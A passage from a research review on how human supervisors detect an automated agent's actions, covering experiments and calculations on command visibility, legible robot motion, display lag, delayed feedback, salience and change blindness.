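Gilbert and colleagues gave supervisors the operator's commands without letting them steer. Their ten participants, aged 20 to 26, watched a cursor and three coloured targets moving from side to side on a screen. The operator, a person at another screen standing in for an automated system, steered the cursor after one of the targets. Participants pressed a key to show which target they thought the operator was following. The operator saw only a single white target, which switched between the three paths during each 90-second trial. It switched only where two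 paths crossed at similar speeds, so that the cursor would not suddenly jump.

The operator steered with a joystick that set the cursor's speed, and each participant sat in front of an identical joystick. In the hidden condition, the participant's joystick stood still. In the other two conditions, a bar connected the joysticks so they moved together, and participants either watched their joystick without touching it or rested a hand on it and let it move the hand. Participants wore headphones playing white noise so they could not hear the operator's joystick.

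| Operator's command | Share of time with the correct target selected | Average delay in selecting it | Operator's tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 86.6% | 0.61 s | 1.15 |
| Visible | 84.7% | 0.56 s | 1.57 |
| Felt | 88.3% | 0.49 s | 1.45 |

Participants were fastest and most accurate when they could feel the command, but the differences in accuracy were small. Over a 90-second trial, they had the correct target selected for about 1.5 seconds longer when they felt the joystick than when they had no access to the command, and about 3.2 seconds longer than when they saw the command. Individual scores varied much more than this, with standard deviations of 7 to 10 percentage points.

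Gilbert and colleagues report only one significant pairwise difference, between feeling the command and seeing it. They don't report one between feeling the command and having no access to it, the comparison that matters most to a designer deciding whether to display the actions at all. They also give no significance test for the delays. The experiment therefore suggests that supervisors may benefit from feeling an operator's commands, but doesn't establish this.

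When the joystick was visible, participants responded a little sooner than when it was hidden, but they had the correct target selected for less of the time. This measure of accuracy includes the time people take to catch up after each switch, so responding sooner should have raised it. Since accuracy was lower instead, participants presumably made more wrong choices. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the joystick and the screen competed for attention, which would fit participants' comments that they had ignored the joystick or found it distracting.

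This doesn't show that touch conveys an agent's actions better than sight. Participants had practised the task with their hand on the moving joystick and with the joystick standing still, but not while watching it move. They probably also had to look away from the targets to see the joystick clearly. An arrow beside the cursor would have avoided this, and participants might have found it more useful than watching the joystick.

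The operator tracked the target less accurately in both display conditions than in the hidden one. The bar added weight to the joystick, and in the felt condition the participant's hand added some resistance. The operator's error was closely related to the participants' performance (correlation 0.87). If a poorly tracked target is harder to identify, the experiment may have underestimated the benefit of both displays. Gilbert and colleagues plan to replace the operator with a motor, which would remove this problem. They expect larger effects but have not yet reported any results.

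### How an action can reveal the goal

Gilbert and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a supervisor might benefit from the command. If the operator follows the proportional rule u(t) = K · (r(t) − y(t)), a supervisor who knows u, y and K can rearrange it to estimate the goal:

r̂(t) = u(t)/K + y(t)

In the simulation, K is 4.3 per second. If the cursor is at 10 centimetres and the joystick command u is 8.6 centimetres per second to the right, then u/K is 2 centimetres and the estimated target position, r̂, is 12 centimetres. If one target is at 9 centimetres and another is at 12, a supervisor who picks the target nearest the cursor will choose the one at 9, but one who also uses the command will choose the one at 12.

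The estimate is not exact because the simulated operator takes 0.14 seconds to react. The command therefore reflects the gap between target and cursor as it was 0.14 seconds earlier, and the estimate is wrong by however much the gap has changed since then:

r(t) − r̂(t) = [r(t) − y(t)] − [r(t − 0.14) − y(t − 0.14)]

A supervisor who uses the cursor's position as the estimate is wrong by the whole gap. In the simulation, using the command reduced the typical error (root mean square) by about 30 per cent, from 0.665 to 0.463. This advantage depends on the gap changing slowly. If the gap oscillated faster than about 1.2 times a second, the estimate with the command would be worse than the cursor's position alone. Showing the command late would also make the estimate less accurate, because the gap would have had longer to change.

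The model probably overestimates how much participants could gain from knowing the command, because it assumes that a supervisor who doesn't know it uses only the cursor's position. But the joystick set the cursor's speed, which participants could see in every condition, so in principle they could have worked out the command without seeing or feeling the joystick. This may be one reason the measured differences in accuracy were so small. Knowing the command would help more where the outcome responds slowly or reveals little about what the agent did.

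### Robot movements that reveal the goal

Some roboticists design a robot's movements to make its goal easier to recognise, which they call legible motion. Suppose a robot arm is about to place a part in one of two neighbouring holes. If it takes the shortest path, an observer may not know which hole it is heading for until it has almost arrived. A legible path to the left-hand hole might first swing further left, which is less efficient but lets the observer guess the goal sooner.

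Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested whether this helps supervisors. Each of their 60 participants watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes, and pushed the arm when they thought it needed correcting. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts for half the participants and 25 per cent for the others. Its movements were legible, direct or deliberately misleading. Ten people saw each of the six combinations of success rate and movement type.

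The type of movement had no significant effect on how often participants missed a necessary correction or made an unnecessary one. There was also no evidence that legible motion led to earlier corrections. With the more successful robot, participants stepped in after an average of 13.6 seconds when the motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was direct.

This is direct evidence from people supervising a robot, but it doesn't show that legible motion is useless. Wang and colleagues point out that ten people per condition may have been too few to detect an effect. Also, in half of the robot's mistakes, it placed the shape near the correct hole instead of in it. Exaggerating the movement towards a hole would do little to reveal such a small miss. With the less successful robot, when its motion was legible or direct, participants typically waited until only 4 or 5 per cent of the path remained.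 By then they could probably see where the arm was going whatever path it had taken.

The robot's success rate had a clearer effect. Participants missed 11.3 per cent of the necessary corrections with the less successful robot and 2.8 per cent with the more successful one. They made unnecessary corrections in 2.0 per cent of the attempts that the less successful robot would have got right, compared with 9.8 per cent for the more successful robot. If we treat a correction as a report of a fault, these averages give a d′ of about 3.3 for the less successful robot and 3.2 for the other. Participants seem to have been about equally good at recognising faults with both robots, but less ready to step in with the one that failed more often.

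Wang and colleagues had instead expected people to trust the better robot more and therefore correct it less. They suggest that participants held the better robot to a higher standard. Fatigue could also have contributed, since the less successful robot needed 48 corrections from each participant and the better one needed 16.

### No direct test of late or faint actions

No published experiment appears to have varied the lag, contrast or salience of an agent's displayed actions and measured what supervisors detect. The visible condition in the Michigan experiment comes closest, but Gilbert and colleagues did not vary the joystick's prominence or delay its movement.

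Experiments on alerts provide some indirect evidence about salience. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) had novices supervise several robots and found that participants were more likely to look at alerts when the display showed them explicitly. In *Brief non-spatial signals facilitate visual search and temporal sensitivity in robot supervision*, Celebi, Kaduk and colleagues (2025) report that a brief signal helped people find what they were looking for even though it did not indicate the location. These results suggest ways to draw attention to an action, but an alert signals that something needs attention, which a line in an action log usually doesn't.

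Evidence about attention to goals and actions is also indirect. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) compared steering a simulated robot arm by joystick with supervising it while it moved on its own. People paid more attention to the area where the object would go when they supervised, which the researchers interpret as a shift away from following the arm's movement. However, the system also used people's gaze to assist control, so they may have looked there partly to instruct the robot. Manual control was also more accurate when the placement had to be precise, so the people who watched the arm less did not always get a better outcome.

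*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined how people supervise software agents that operate websites containing dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. Participants saw the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Seeing the actions influenced their decisions, as they often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll down a page. But eight participants described switching between the two panels and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to infer why the agent had made its choices. While trying to understand the agent, participants paid less attention to the website and could more easily overlook its dark patterns. One participant wanted the agent to highlight the important terms instead of showing a long account of its thoughts.

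## How display lag changes what supervisors detect

A supervisor with a late display sees an old state of the agent and its work. If actions and outcomes are delayed by different amounts, the supervisor may also connect an outcome with the wrong action. The delay also leaves less time to stop a harmful action once it appears. A lag that is harmless in one of these ways may be serious in another. Without a direct experiment on supervisors, the evidence comes from a calculation, experiments on learning, and people who operated machines remotely.

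### Seeing an old state

The tracking model by Gilbert and colleagues can help estimate how quickly lag removes the benefit of seeing an agent's actions. In their model, the supervisor works out the goal from the agent's command and the cursor's current position. The extension below adds display lag, which they did not include. It is an original calculation, and no experiment has tested it.

Let e = r − y be the gap between the goal and the outcome, and let τ be the time the agent takes to react to the gap. Suppose the command appears on the display L seconds late while the cursor's position is current. The command then reflects the gap as it was τ + L seconds ago, so the supervisor's estimate of the goal is wrong by

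r(t) − r̂(t) = e(t) − e(t − τ − L)

A supervisor who ignores the command and takes the cursor's position as the estimate is wrong by e(t). If the gap swings back and forth as a sine wave with a frequency of ω radians per second, the first error divided by the second, comparing their typical sizes, is

ratio = 2 · |sin(ω(τ + L)/2)|

The command helps as long as the ratio is below 1. The table uses the reaction time from the original simulation, 0.14 seconds.

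| Lag of the command | Ratio when the gap swings once every 6.3 s (ω = 1) | Ratio when the gap swings once every 3.1 s (ω = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 s | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 s | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| 1 s | 1.08 | 1.82 |

The command stops helping at a lag of about 0.91 seconds with the slower swing and about 0.38 seconds with the faster one. In general, it stops helping when τ + L reaches a sixth of the time one full swing takes. These swing speeds are realistic for tracking experiments. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag* (Adams, 1961), the target followed a mixture of four sine waves, the fastest at 16 cycles a minute. If the gap swung at that speed, the command would stop helping at a lag of just under half a second.

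A late command can be worse than none. In the earlier example, the cursor is at 10 centimetres, the target is at 12 and the command is 8.6 centimetres per second. If the target stands still, the cursor has almost reached it one second later and the true command is close to zero, but a display with a one-second lag still shows 8.6. A supervisor who adds the old gap of 2 centimetres to the cursor's new position will place the target at 14 centimetres. If there is another target at 14, the supervisor will pick the wrong one.

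The calculation assumes that the supervisor does not correct for the lag. A supervisor who knows that the command is a second old could combine it with the cursor's position a second ago to get a good estimate of where the target was then. When the target rarely changes, that estimate is nearly as useful as knowing where the target is now. If a robot arm is heading for the same slot throughout, the only effect of the lag is that its supervisor identifies the slot a second late.

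A supervisor could also give old commands less weight. For a sine wave, the best approach is to multiply the estimated gap by cos(ω(τ + L)), which reduces the ratio to |sin(ω(τ + L))|. With the slower swing and a one-second lag, the ratio falls from 1.08 to 0.91. It cannot exceed 1, so a supervisor who corrects perfectly is never worse off for seeing the command. People would probably manage this correction only roughly by eye.

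Real gaps are more irregular than a sine wave. In general, an uncorrected late command helps if the gap now and the gap τ + L seconds ago have a correlation above 0.5. So a lag that is too long for one agent can be negligible for another whose actions change slowly. If an autopilot's correction grows steadily for 20 minutes before it reaches its limit, a display five seconds late understates the correction by less than half a per cent of that limit. A faster display would therefore not have helped the crew in Norman's fuel-leak case, where the control wheel turned slowly.

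All this applies when the display shows the agent's command late but the outcome on time. If the command, the cursor and the targets are all delayed by one second, they are still consistent with each other, and the supervisor reaches the same conclusion one second later than without lag.

### Connecting outcomes with the actions that caused them

When two parts of a display are delayed by different amounts, the supervisor has to work out which action caused which outcome. Suppose an agent acts every 2 seconds, each action takes effect at once, and the action log runs 6 seconds behind a live view of the work. Each change in the work then appears beside an action from three steps earlier, and a supervisor who reads the two panels together will attribute the change to the wrong action.

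The same difficulty arises when the display is immediate but the outcome takes time. A coding agent might make 16 changes to a program and then run the tests. If a test fails, the supervisor knows that something went wrong but not which change caused it. If a single change caused the failure, the supervisor can find it in four more test runs by testing the version halfway through the changes and repeating this with the half that contains the fault. Running the tests after every change would have identified the faulty change immediately. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards, use the term "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of working out which actions led to an outcome.

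Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people deal with this problem when two AI systems advise them. They analysed the play of 26 people who each completed six rounds of a naval battle game. In each round, the player had five aircraft with which to defend one carrier and attack another. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, DefenseAI suggested how many aircraft to launch in defence and OffenseAI suggested how many to send to attack, and the player then decided. A final score appeared at the end of the round.

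The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, but DefenseAI's advice amounted to launching them together as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defence. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people often failed to identify which decisions had caused a poor result and blamed the wrong adviser. They suggest that players kept aircraft in reserve because they saw a loss as a sign of too little defence.

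This conclusion calls for caution for several reasons. Parakh and Feigh inferred whom the players blamed from how they changed their play. They also asked players about bad advice from each system, but have not analysed the answers. The "best" strategy was the one that scored highest in these games. Players who had launched their defenders all at once often changed strategy after a bad game, so some may have recognised that the defence was at fault without finding the right remedy.

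The experiment also can't show how much the delay contributed, because no group received immediate feedback on each decision. Players could see a running score, so the feedback wasn't entirely delayed. They chose the allocations themselves, so they were closer to operators with advisers than to supervisors. The study shows a plausible way for supervisors of several agents to go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

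Delay can bias people's judgements even when they know which choice produced which result. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026), participants chose repeatedly between coloured rectangles or patterned discs and had to learn how many points each was worth. Some of the points for a choice appeared at once, and the rest appeared after the next choice. Participants had no reason to care more about the points that appeared first, because both parts counted equally towards a payment made at the end of the session.

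Participants nevertheless gave the immediate points 2.4 times as much weight as the delayed ones in the first study and 1.4 times as much in the second. Suppose one option is worth 10 points, 7 immediate and 3 delayed, and another is worth 12, 4 immediate and 8 delayed. Someone who weights immediate points 2.4 times as heavily would value the first at 19.8 and the second at 17.6, and choose the worse option. With a factor of 1.4, the values would be 12.8 and 13.6, and they would choose the better one. In the first study, participants chose correctly 88 per cent of the time when the better option had the larger immediate part, but only 53 per cent of the time when the worse option did.

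The bias grew as participants gained experience. It also appeared in 57 people who watched 63 choices by an earlier participant before choosing for themselves. They gave immediate points about 1.8 times as much weight, so the bias does not depend on learning from one's own choices. This part of the research is closest to supervision, although these people watched another person's choices and did not look for faults.

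In the second study, Cotet and colleagues also recorded where people looked. Participants spent only slightly longer on the immediate points than on the delayed ones, and those who looked longer at the immediate points did not show a stronger bias, so making delayed results easier to see might do little to correct the bias. Across all four studies in which people made their own choices, a model without any bias best fit about a third of the participants.

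The supervisor of a coding agent might make a similar mistake. Test results arrive within minutes, but a customer's bug report may arrive two weeks later. A supervisor who gives the tests too much weight may keep trusting an agent whose work looks good at first but causes trouble later. This extrapolates from the experiment, where the delayed points arrived after just one more choice.

### Remote control under delay

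Much of what researchers know about late displays comes from operators who control a machine from far away, and not from supervisors.

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed people on a simple manipulation task and found that, under certain circumstances, performance without delay could predict how long the task would take with it. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, describes the behaviour that makes this possible. Most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement without feedback, stopped until the display caught up, and then made the next movement. A simplified version of the prediction is

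time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × delay

If a task takes 10 seconds without delay and requires six waits, it takes about 31 seconds with a delay of 3.5 seconds.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested this with a more capable mechanical arm. He delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running video tape between two recorders. Three operators stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay particularly affected the parts of a task that required precision, and final positioning took up a larger share of the total time.

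Move-and-wait seems to come naturally to people. Participants adopted it in early trials for *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, which studied a problem in remote surgery using delays of up to 2.5 seconds. The experimenters had to impose a time limit and a pace to prevent it.

The strategy works only if nothing important happens during the wait, so even much shorter delays can ruin a fast task. In *ExtremControl* (2026), an operator controlled a humanoid robot that had to return a ping-pong ball. The return rate fell from 80 to 20 per cent as the delay increased, and had already reached 30 per cent at about 150 milliseconds. These percentages are rough because there were only ten attempts per task.

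Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick. They delayed the joystick's signal to the robot by 0 to 500 milliseconds but did not delay the display. A late command and a late picture feel much alike to the operator because both postpone the visible response. People drove significantly more slowly and strayed further from the route with a 300-millisecond delay than with a 200-millisecond one. Their brain activity had already changed between the 100- and 200-millisecond delays, in a way that earlier research associates with greater mental workload.

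None of these figures gives a safe limit for a supervisor's display. An operator who sees an old error may correct it a second time, overshoot and then have to correct the overshoot. The same can happen with an automatic controller. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes 180 simulated drives in which a controller tried to keep a vehicle in its lane using delayed images. It drove reliably with delays below 150 milliseconds, but few drives succeeded once the delay exceeded about 225 milliseconds. If only the supervisor's display is late, and the agent's own sensors are prompt, the lag doesn't affect the agent's steering. A 200-millisecond lag then delays the supervisor by 200 milliseconds, which will often be unimportant.

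Supervisors can use something like move-and-wait if the agent stops for approval after every action. The time adds up in the same way. If an agent makes 200 tool calls, and each takes 2 seconds to appear and 10 seconds to read, the approvals add 40 minutes. If the agent doesn't stop, it can keep acting while the supervisor waits for the display to catch up, whereas in move-and-wait the arm stays still while the operator waits.

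### Less time to intervene

A supervisor can stop a harmful action only if the display lag and the response together fit inside the intervention window, W:

L + N + D + A ≤ W

where L is the display lag, N is the time to notice the problem, D is the time to decide what to do and A is the time to do it. A includes any delay before a stop command reaches the agent.

The terms are worth separating because different parts of the system affect them. *A Multi-Scale Cognitive Interaction Model of Instrument Operations* (2024) makes a similar distinction in a simulation of teams who run experiments at the Linac Coherent Light Source, an X-ray laser in California. The model separates the ability to recognise that an action is necessary, which depends partly on the instrument's display, from the time it takes to carry out the action, which depends partly on the controls. Similarly, a supervisor with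 an excellent display may still act too late if the stop button is three menus deep.

In a hypothetical case, an agent acts every 2 seconds and its log refreshes every 30 seconds. Just before a refresh, the supervisor may be unaware of the last 15 actions. Once a harmful action appears on the screen, the supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice it, 10 to decide what to do and 3 to stop the agent, which is 18 seconds in total. If the action happens just after a refresh, it takes 30 seconds to appear, so the supervisor stops the agent 48 seconds after it happened. By then the agent has taken about 24 more actions.

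If the action happens just before a refresh, the supervisor stops the agent after just over 18 seconds. Whether the supervisor stops it in time therefore depends partly on when the action happens. The table gives the share of harmful actions that this supervisor would stop in time if the actions were equally likely to happen at any point between refreshes.

| Intervention window | Log refreshes every 30 s | Log refreshes every 10 s | Log updates immediately |
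|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 s | 7% | 20% | 100% |
| 40 s | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A supervisor who needs 18 seconds to respond after seeing an action can intervene within a 60-second window whether the log updates immediately or every 30 seconds. If the window is 15 seconds, the supervisor will be too late even with immediate updates. Faster updates help only when the window is between 18 seconds and 48 seconds, which is the response time plus the longest update delay. A team deciding whether to speed up its log should therefore first estimate the intervention window and its supervisors' response time.

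Real supervisors vary, so the change from failure to success would be less abrupt than in the table. The table also assumes that the supervisor always notices the problem and that noticing time doesn't depend on lag. The second assumption is probably too optimistic when 15 new lines appear at once. A supervisor who reads one line a second from oldest to newest doesn't reach the newest action for about 15 seconds, although it may be the easiest to stop.

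A display lag of one second can be small compared with the time a supervisor takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. Pilots in the experiment by Vreuls and colleagues needed several seconds just to notice an autopilot fault, and crew members in the United Airlines study needed up to 4 minutes to recognise and correct a problem. The lag still matters if the supervisor has less than a second to spare.

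### Constant, variable and unnoticed lag

A constant lag preserves the order of events and the time between them, so supervisors who know that the display is five seconds behind can allow for it. When they see a robot arm begin a ten-second movement, they know it is already halfway through. But watching alone may not reveal the lag, because the agent still looks normal. An operator can detect it by moving a joystick and seeing how long the machine takes to respond, which a supervisor who gives no commands can't do.

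A slow agent, by contrast, can be obvious. In *Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking* (Stedtler, Fantasia and colleagues, 2025), 17 people played noughts and crosses against a humanoid robot. With 11 of them, the robot sometimes paused for 4 or 10 seconds with its hand above the board before placing a ball. During these pauses, people spent a larger share of the time looking at the robot's face. In two of the five matches with pauses, they also looked significantly more at its hand.

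The players sat opposite the robot and saw everything without delay, so someone could still have prevented the move while the hand hovered. If the robot had moved without pausing and the players had watched it on a screen with a constant ten-second lag, they would have seen a smooth movement with nothing suspicious about it, and the ball would already have been in place by the time they saw it. The players were the robot's opponents with no supervisory task, so the study doesn't show how well a supervisor would use such a pause.

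Variable lag makes a pause on the display ambiguous, since either the agent or the connection may have stopped. It can also show events in the wrong order. Suppose an outcome occurs half a second after the action that caused it and takes 2 seconds to appear on the display. The log entry for the action takes between 1 and 5 seconds to appear, with every delay in that range equally likely. The outcome then appears 2.5 seconds after the action, and the log entry has a five in eight chance of appearing after the outcome. When it does, the supervisor sees the effect before its cause and may attribute it to the previous action. Time stamps would prevent this mistake if the supervisor reads them.

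Lag often varies on real networks. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) note that delays in remote driving can depend on location, network congestion and the weather. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, warns that variable delays and lost data can easily destabilise systems in which the operator feels forces from a distant robot.

Some evidence points the other way. *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency* (2025) reports larger errors and longer completion times with a fixed delay than with one that varied at random. But the comparison is fair only if the average delay was the same in both conditions, because a random delay that is often short may be easier to handle than a fixed one that is always long. These results also come from people operating a robot. Operators know which commands they have just given, so they hardly face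 a supervisor's main difficulty with variable lag, which is working out what caused what.

A display can make a variable lag constant by delaying every item as long as the slowest one. In the example with the log, both actions and outcomes would then appear exactly 5 seconds late. The supervisor would see every action before its outcome, but actions would appear 2 seconds later than before on average, and outcomes 3 seconds later. The added delay is worthwhile when the supervisor is trying to find out which of an agent's edits broke a program, but not when the supervisor has only a few seconds to stop the agent from sending an email that nobody can recall.

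## How low salience changes what supervisors detect

Supervisors can fail to report an action even when the display shows it immediately. The text may have too little contrast to read, or it may be readable but fail to attract the supervisor's attention. It may change while the supervisor is blinking or closing a window. Or the supervisor may see it and decide it doesn't matter. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from pilots in flight simulators and students watching maps. Two experiments tested people who supervised a simulated agent, but neither displayed the agent's actions more faintly.

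### Too little contrast to see

Contrast depends on the background as much as on the item. In the earlier example, grey text with a brightness of 60 units on a panel of 50 units had a contrast of 0.2. If the interface highlights that row by raising its background brightness to 58 units, the contrast falls to 2/58, or about 0.03. Reflections also lower contrast, because they add the same amount of light to the text and the panel. Sunlight that adds 100 units to both reduces the contrast from 0.2 to 10/150, or about 0.07. A designer who checks the text in a dim office may approve a display that a supervisor can barely read beside a window.

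An item can also be hard to detect because its colour resembles its surroundings or its new shape resembles its old one. Durlach and Chen (2003), in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, had 18 students watch an army map for changes. The map never held more than two symbols. When a symbol changed to show a different type of vehicle, students noticed 86 to 88 per cent of changes to or from the simple reconnaissance symbol, but only 53 per cent of changes between the more complex symbols for wheeled and armoured vehicles. They took longer to notice changes to red symbols in the middle of the map, where there was red lettering and red lines. The students were watching for changes and had no agent to supervise.

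In signal detection terms, a fainter cue has a lower d′. The illustrative table below uses the formulas from the opening section to compare a clear display with a faint one.

| False-alarm rate | Hits with the clear display (d′ = 2.5) | Hits with the faint display (d′ = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 26% |
| 16% | 93% | 50% |
| 44% | 99% | 80% |

If a supervisor wrongly reports 5 per cent of normal actions as faults, the criterion λ is 1.645. The hit rate is then Φ(2.5 − 1.645), about 80 per cent, with the clear display and Φ(1.0 − 1.645), about 26 per cent, with the faint one. A supervisor with the faint display can also reach 80 per cent by lowering λ to about 0.16, which means reporting faults on weaker evidence. But because the evidence for normal and faulty actions overlaps, the lower criterion also raises the false-alarm rate to 44 per cent.

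Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are faulty and each report takes one minute to check. With the clear display and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the supervisor finds 8 faults and spends just under an hour checking reports. With the faint display, finding the same 8 faults takes more than seven hours of checking.

The formulas assume that the supervisor looks at every action. A supervisor with the clear display who looks at only a third of the actions would catch about 27 per cent of the faults, almost the same as one with the faint display who looks at all of them. A more lenient criterion would not help the first supervisor much, because they would still miss the faults in the actions they skip.

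### Readable, but nobody looks

Pilots face this problem with flight mode annunciators, small indicators that show what the autopilot is set to do. In 2004, Nikolic, Orr and Sarter varied the clutter, the layout and the salience of changes in simulated annunciators, and tested whether people noticed the changes. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers used the results to tune N-SEEV, a computer model that adds noticing to the SEEV model of attention.

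N-SEEV simulates an eye that makes two movements a second around a display. Salience, effort, expectancy and value determine where it goes. An event then appears on the display, with its own salience, expectancy and value, and the model records how long the eye takes to land on it. If this takes more than 7.5 seconds, the event counts as missed. Repeating the simulation many times gives a predicted miss rate.

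A simplified version makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose each look has the same chance q of landing on the event, whatever happened before. The eye makes 15 looks in 7.5 seconds, so

miss rate = (1 − q)¹⁵

An indicator that attracts one look in 20 would go unnoticed 46 per cent of the time. That would fall to 21 per cent at one look in 10 and about 4 per cent at one in 5. A modest gain in salience can therefore greatly reduce how often people miss an indicator they rarely look at.

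After tuning, the full model's predictions correlated above 0.95 with the noticing times and miss rates that Nikolic, Orr and Sarter had measured. This is weak evidence for the model because the modelers had chosen its settings to fit those results. The 7.5-second limit, for example, had no firm basis beyond the good fit. The part of the model that predicts where people look has separate support. In *NT-SEEV*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009) report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and where pilots looked in a simulated Boeing 747 cockpit.

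Wickens and colleagues then tested the tuned model on data from 25 simulator studies in which pilots faced unexpected events, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light. The pilots missed 32 per cent of the events on average.

| Unexpected event | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Outside the window, first surprise of the experiment | 50% |
| Outside the window, after an earlier surprise | 23% |
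| Inside the cockpit, first surprise | 41% |
| Inside the cockpit, after an earlier surprise | 41% |
| Outside, first surprise, with a three-dimensional display of the route | 55% |
| Outside, first surprise, without that display | 33% |

The route display guided pilots well but kept their eyes inside the cockpit. Many of the studies of first surprises used this display, which may explain part of the difference in detection between first and later surprises outside the window.

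The model correctly predicted which of two conditions would have more misses in all three comparisons that the researchers chose. Its six predicted miss rates were all within 14 percentage points of the measured rates, and four were within 7. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.73, which is not significant by the usual test because six points require a correlation of about 0.81. The model is better suited to finding poor layouts than to predicting precise miss rates.

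These comparisons concern surprise, location and competing displays more than salience. In *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2011) tested a model of this kind against an alert-detection experiment. The model predicted how misses and response times changed with colour similarity, the alert's distance from the display's centre and background movement. By extension, a line in an agent's action log may be harder to notice beside a window of fast-scrolling program output, even if the line's contrast stays the same. No one has tested this on supervisors of software agents.

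A miss in a simulator may also correspond to a late detection in real life. Wickens and colleagues had hoped to include accident reports, but found that in nearly all of the most relevant ones, the pilots eventually noticed the problem. Noticing a problem doesn't help once it is too late to intervene. They also cite the crash of an airliner in the Everglades, where the crew had accidentally disengaged the autopilot and a low-altitude alert followed.

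### Changes that coincide with an interruption

When one item on a still display changes, the flicker or movement usually draws the viewer's eye. If the viewer blinks or the whole screen flashes at that moment, this signal no longer stands out. The viewer then has to compare the new display with a memory of the old one, which people do badly. Psychologists call this failure to notice a change "change blindness."

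Durlach and Chen interrupted their students with pop-up windows that asked them to do a small task, such as sending a message. The students noticed only about half of the map changes that appeared while they were doing the task or at the moment the last window closed. For each of the 11 changes tested this way, the detection rate was no higher than for the same kind of change without an interruption.

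Without interruptions, the students noticed every symbol that appeared or disappeared. They did worse with less conspicuous changes, missing more than a quarter of short moves by symbols near the edge of the map. They noticed about 90 per cent of increases in a message counter, but took nearly 8 seconds on average, compared with 1.5 to 3.5 seconds for the other changes. A number that changes in place is easy to overlook for a while, even when people know they should watch it.

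This was an easy version of the task, because the students knew which kinds of change to expect, had practised reporting them and had at most two symbols to watch. But they were new to the system, and a soldier might pay more attention to a small move by an enemy vehicle.

Supervisors of software agents could face a similar interruption. Suppose a coding agent opens a window to ask for permission to run a test. While the supervisor reads the request and closes the window, the status line behind it changes from "reading files" to "deleting files". The supervisor can still find the change in the last few lines if the display keeps a log, but must rely on memory if the new status overwrites the old one. This example applies the map result to a different task, where the size of the effect could be quite different.

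### Warnings for people who supervise robots

Bahodi and colleagues measured how a conspicuous cue affected people supervising agents. Twenty-two people, mostly students, watched three or six simulated robots follow planned routes on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its route at 15 degrees. Six seconds later, it either corrected itself or stopped. Participants could intervene by selecting the robot in a list beside the map and clicking a point on its route. They earned points for keeping the robots on course.

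Each participant worked with both group sizes, with and without warnings, for two and a half minutes per condition. When warnings were on, an orange icon appeared in the list as soon as a robot drifted. The drift looked the same on the map in all conditions, so the experiment shows what a conspicuous extra cue can do but doesn't test what happens when the agent's own actions become fainter.

| Average effect of adding warnings | Three robots | Six robots |
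|---|---|---|
| Faster correction of a drifting robot | 1.0 s | 2.1 s |
| Fewer robots that stopped, per session | 0.5 (not significant) | 1.5 |

With six robots, the warnings saved participants about two of the six seconds they had before a robot stopped or corrected itself. The warnings helped less with three robots, probably because people could watch three routes on the map fairly easily. One participant said the number of robots mattered less than whether there were warnings.

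In the typical session with six robots and no warnings, the robots corrected themselves in about 18 per cent of cases. In the other three conditions the typical figure was zero, because participants usually intervened first. One participant reported trusting the robots more after seeing them recover before the participant could react. This suggests that a supervisor who is slow to notice faults may come to overestimate the agent's ability.

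The ratings only partly support this idea. Participants rated the robots as more capable when there were six. But the total number of faults was the same for both group sizes, so each robot in the larger group went wrong half as often, which alone could explain the ratings. If slow detection were the main cause, participants should also have given higher ratings when there were no warnings, and Bahodi and colleagues report no such effect.

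Warnings also changed where people looked. More than half of the participants said that, with warnings on, they used the map mainly to steer robots back to their routes. They watched the list for the next icon instead of following the robots, and some described losing their overview. This evidence comes from interviews, and the experiment did not test how well participants knew where the robots were. The warnings were always right in the experiment, but a supervisor who watches only the list could easily miss a robot that drifted without an icon appearing.

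### Seen and dismissed

When supervisors can respond only by intervening, a decision to wait looks the same as a failure to notice. One participant in the robot experiment preferred to watch and never corrected a drifting robot. Bahodi and colleagues left this person out of the analysis, but in a record of mouse clicks alone, the same behaviour would have looked like a complete failure to notice anything. Two others said they were more willing to let the robots correct themselves when there were many robots.

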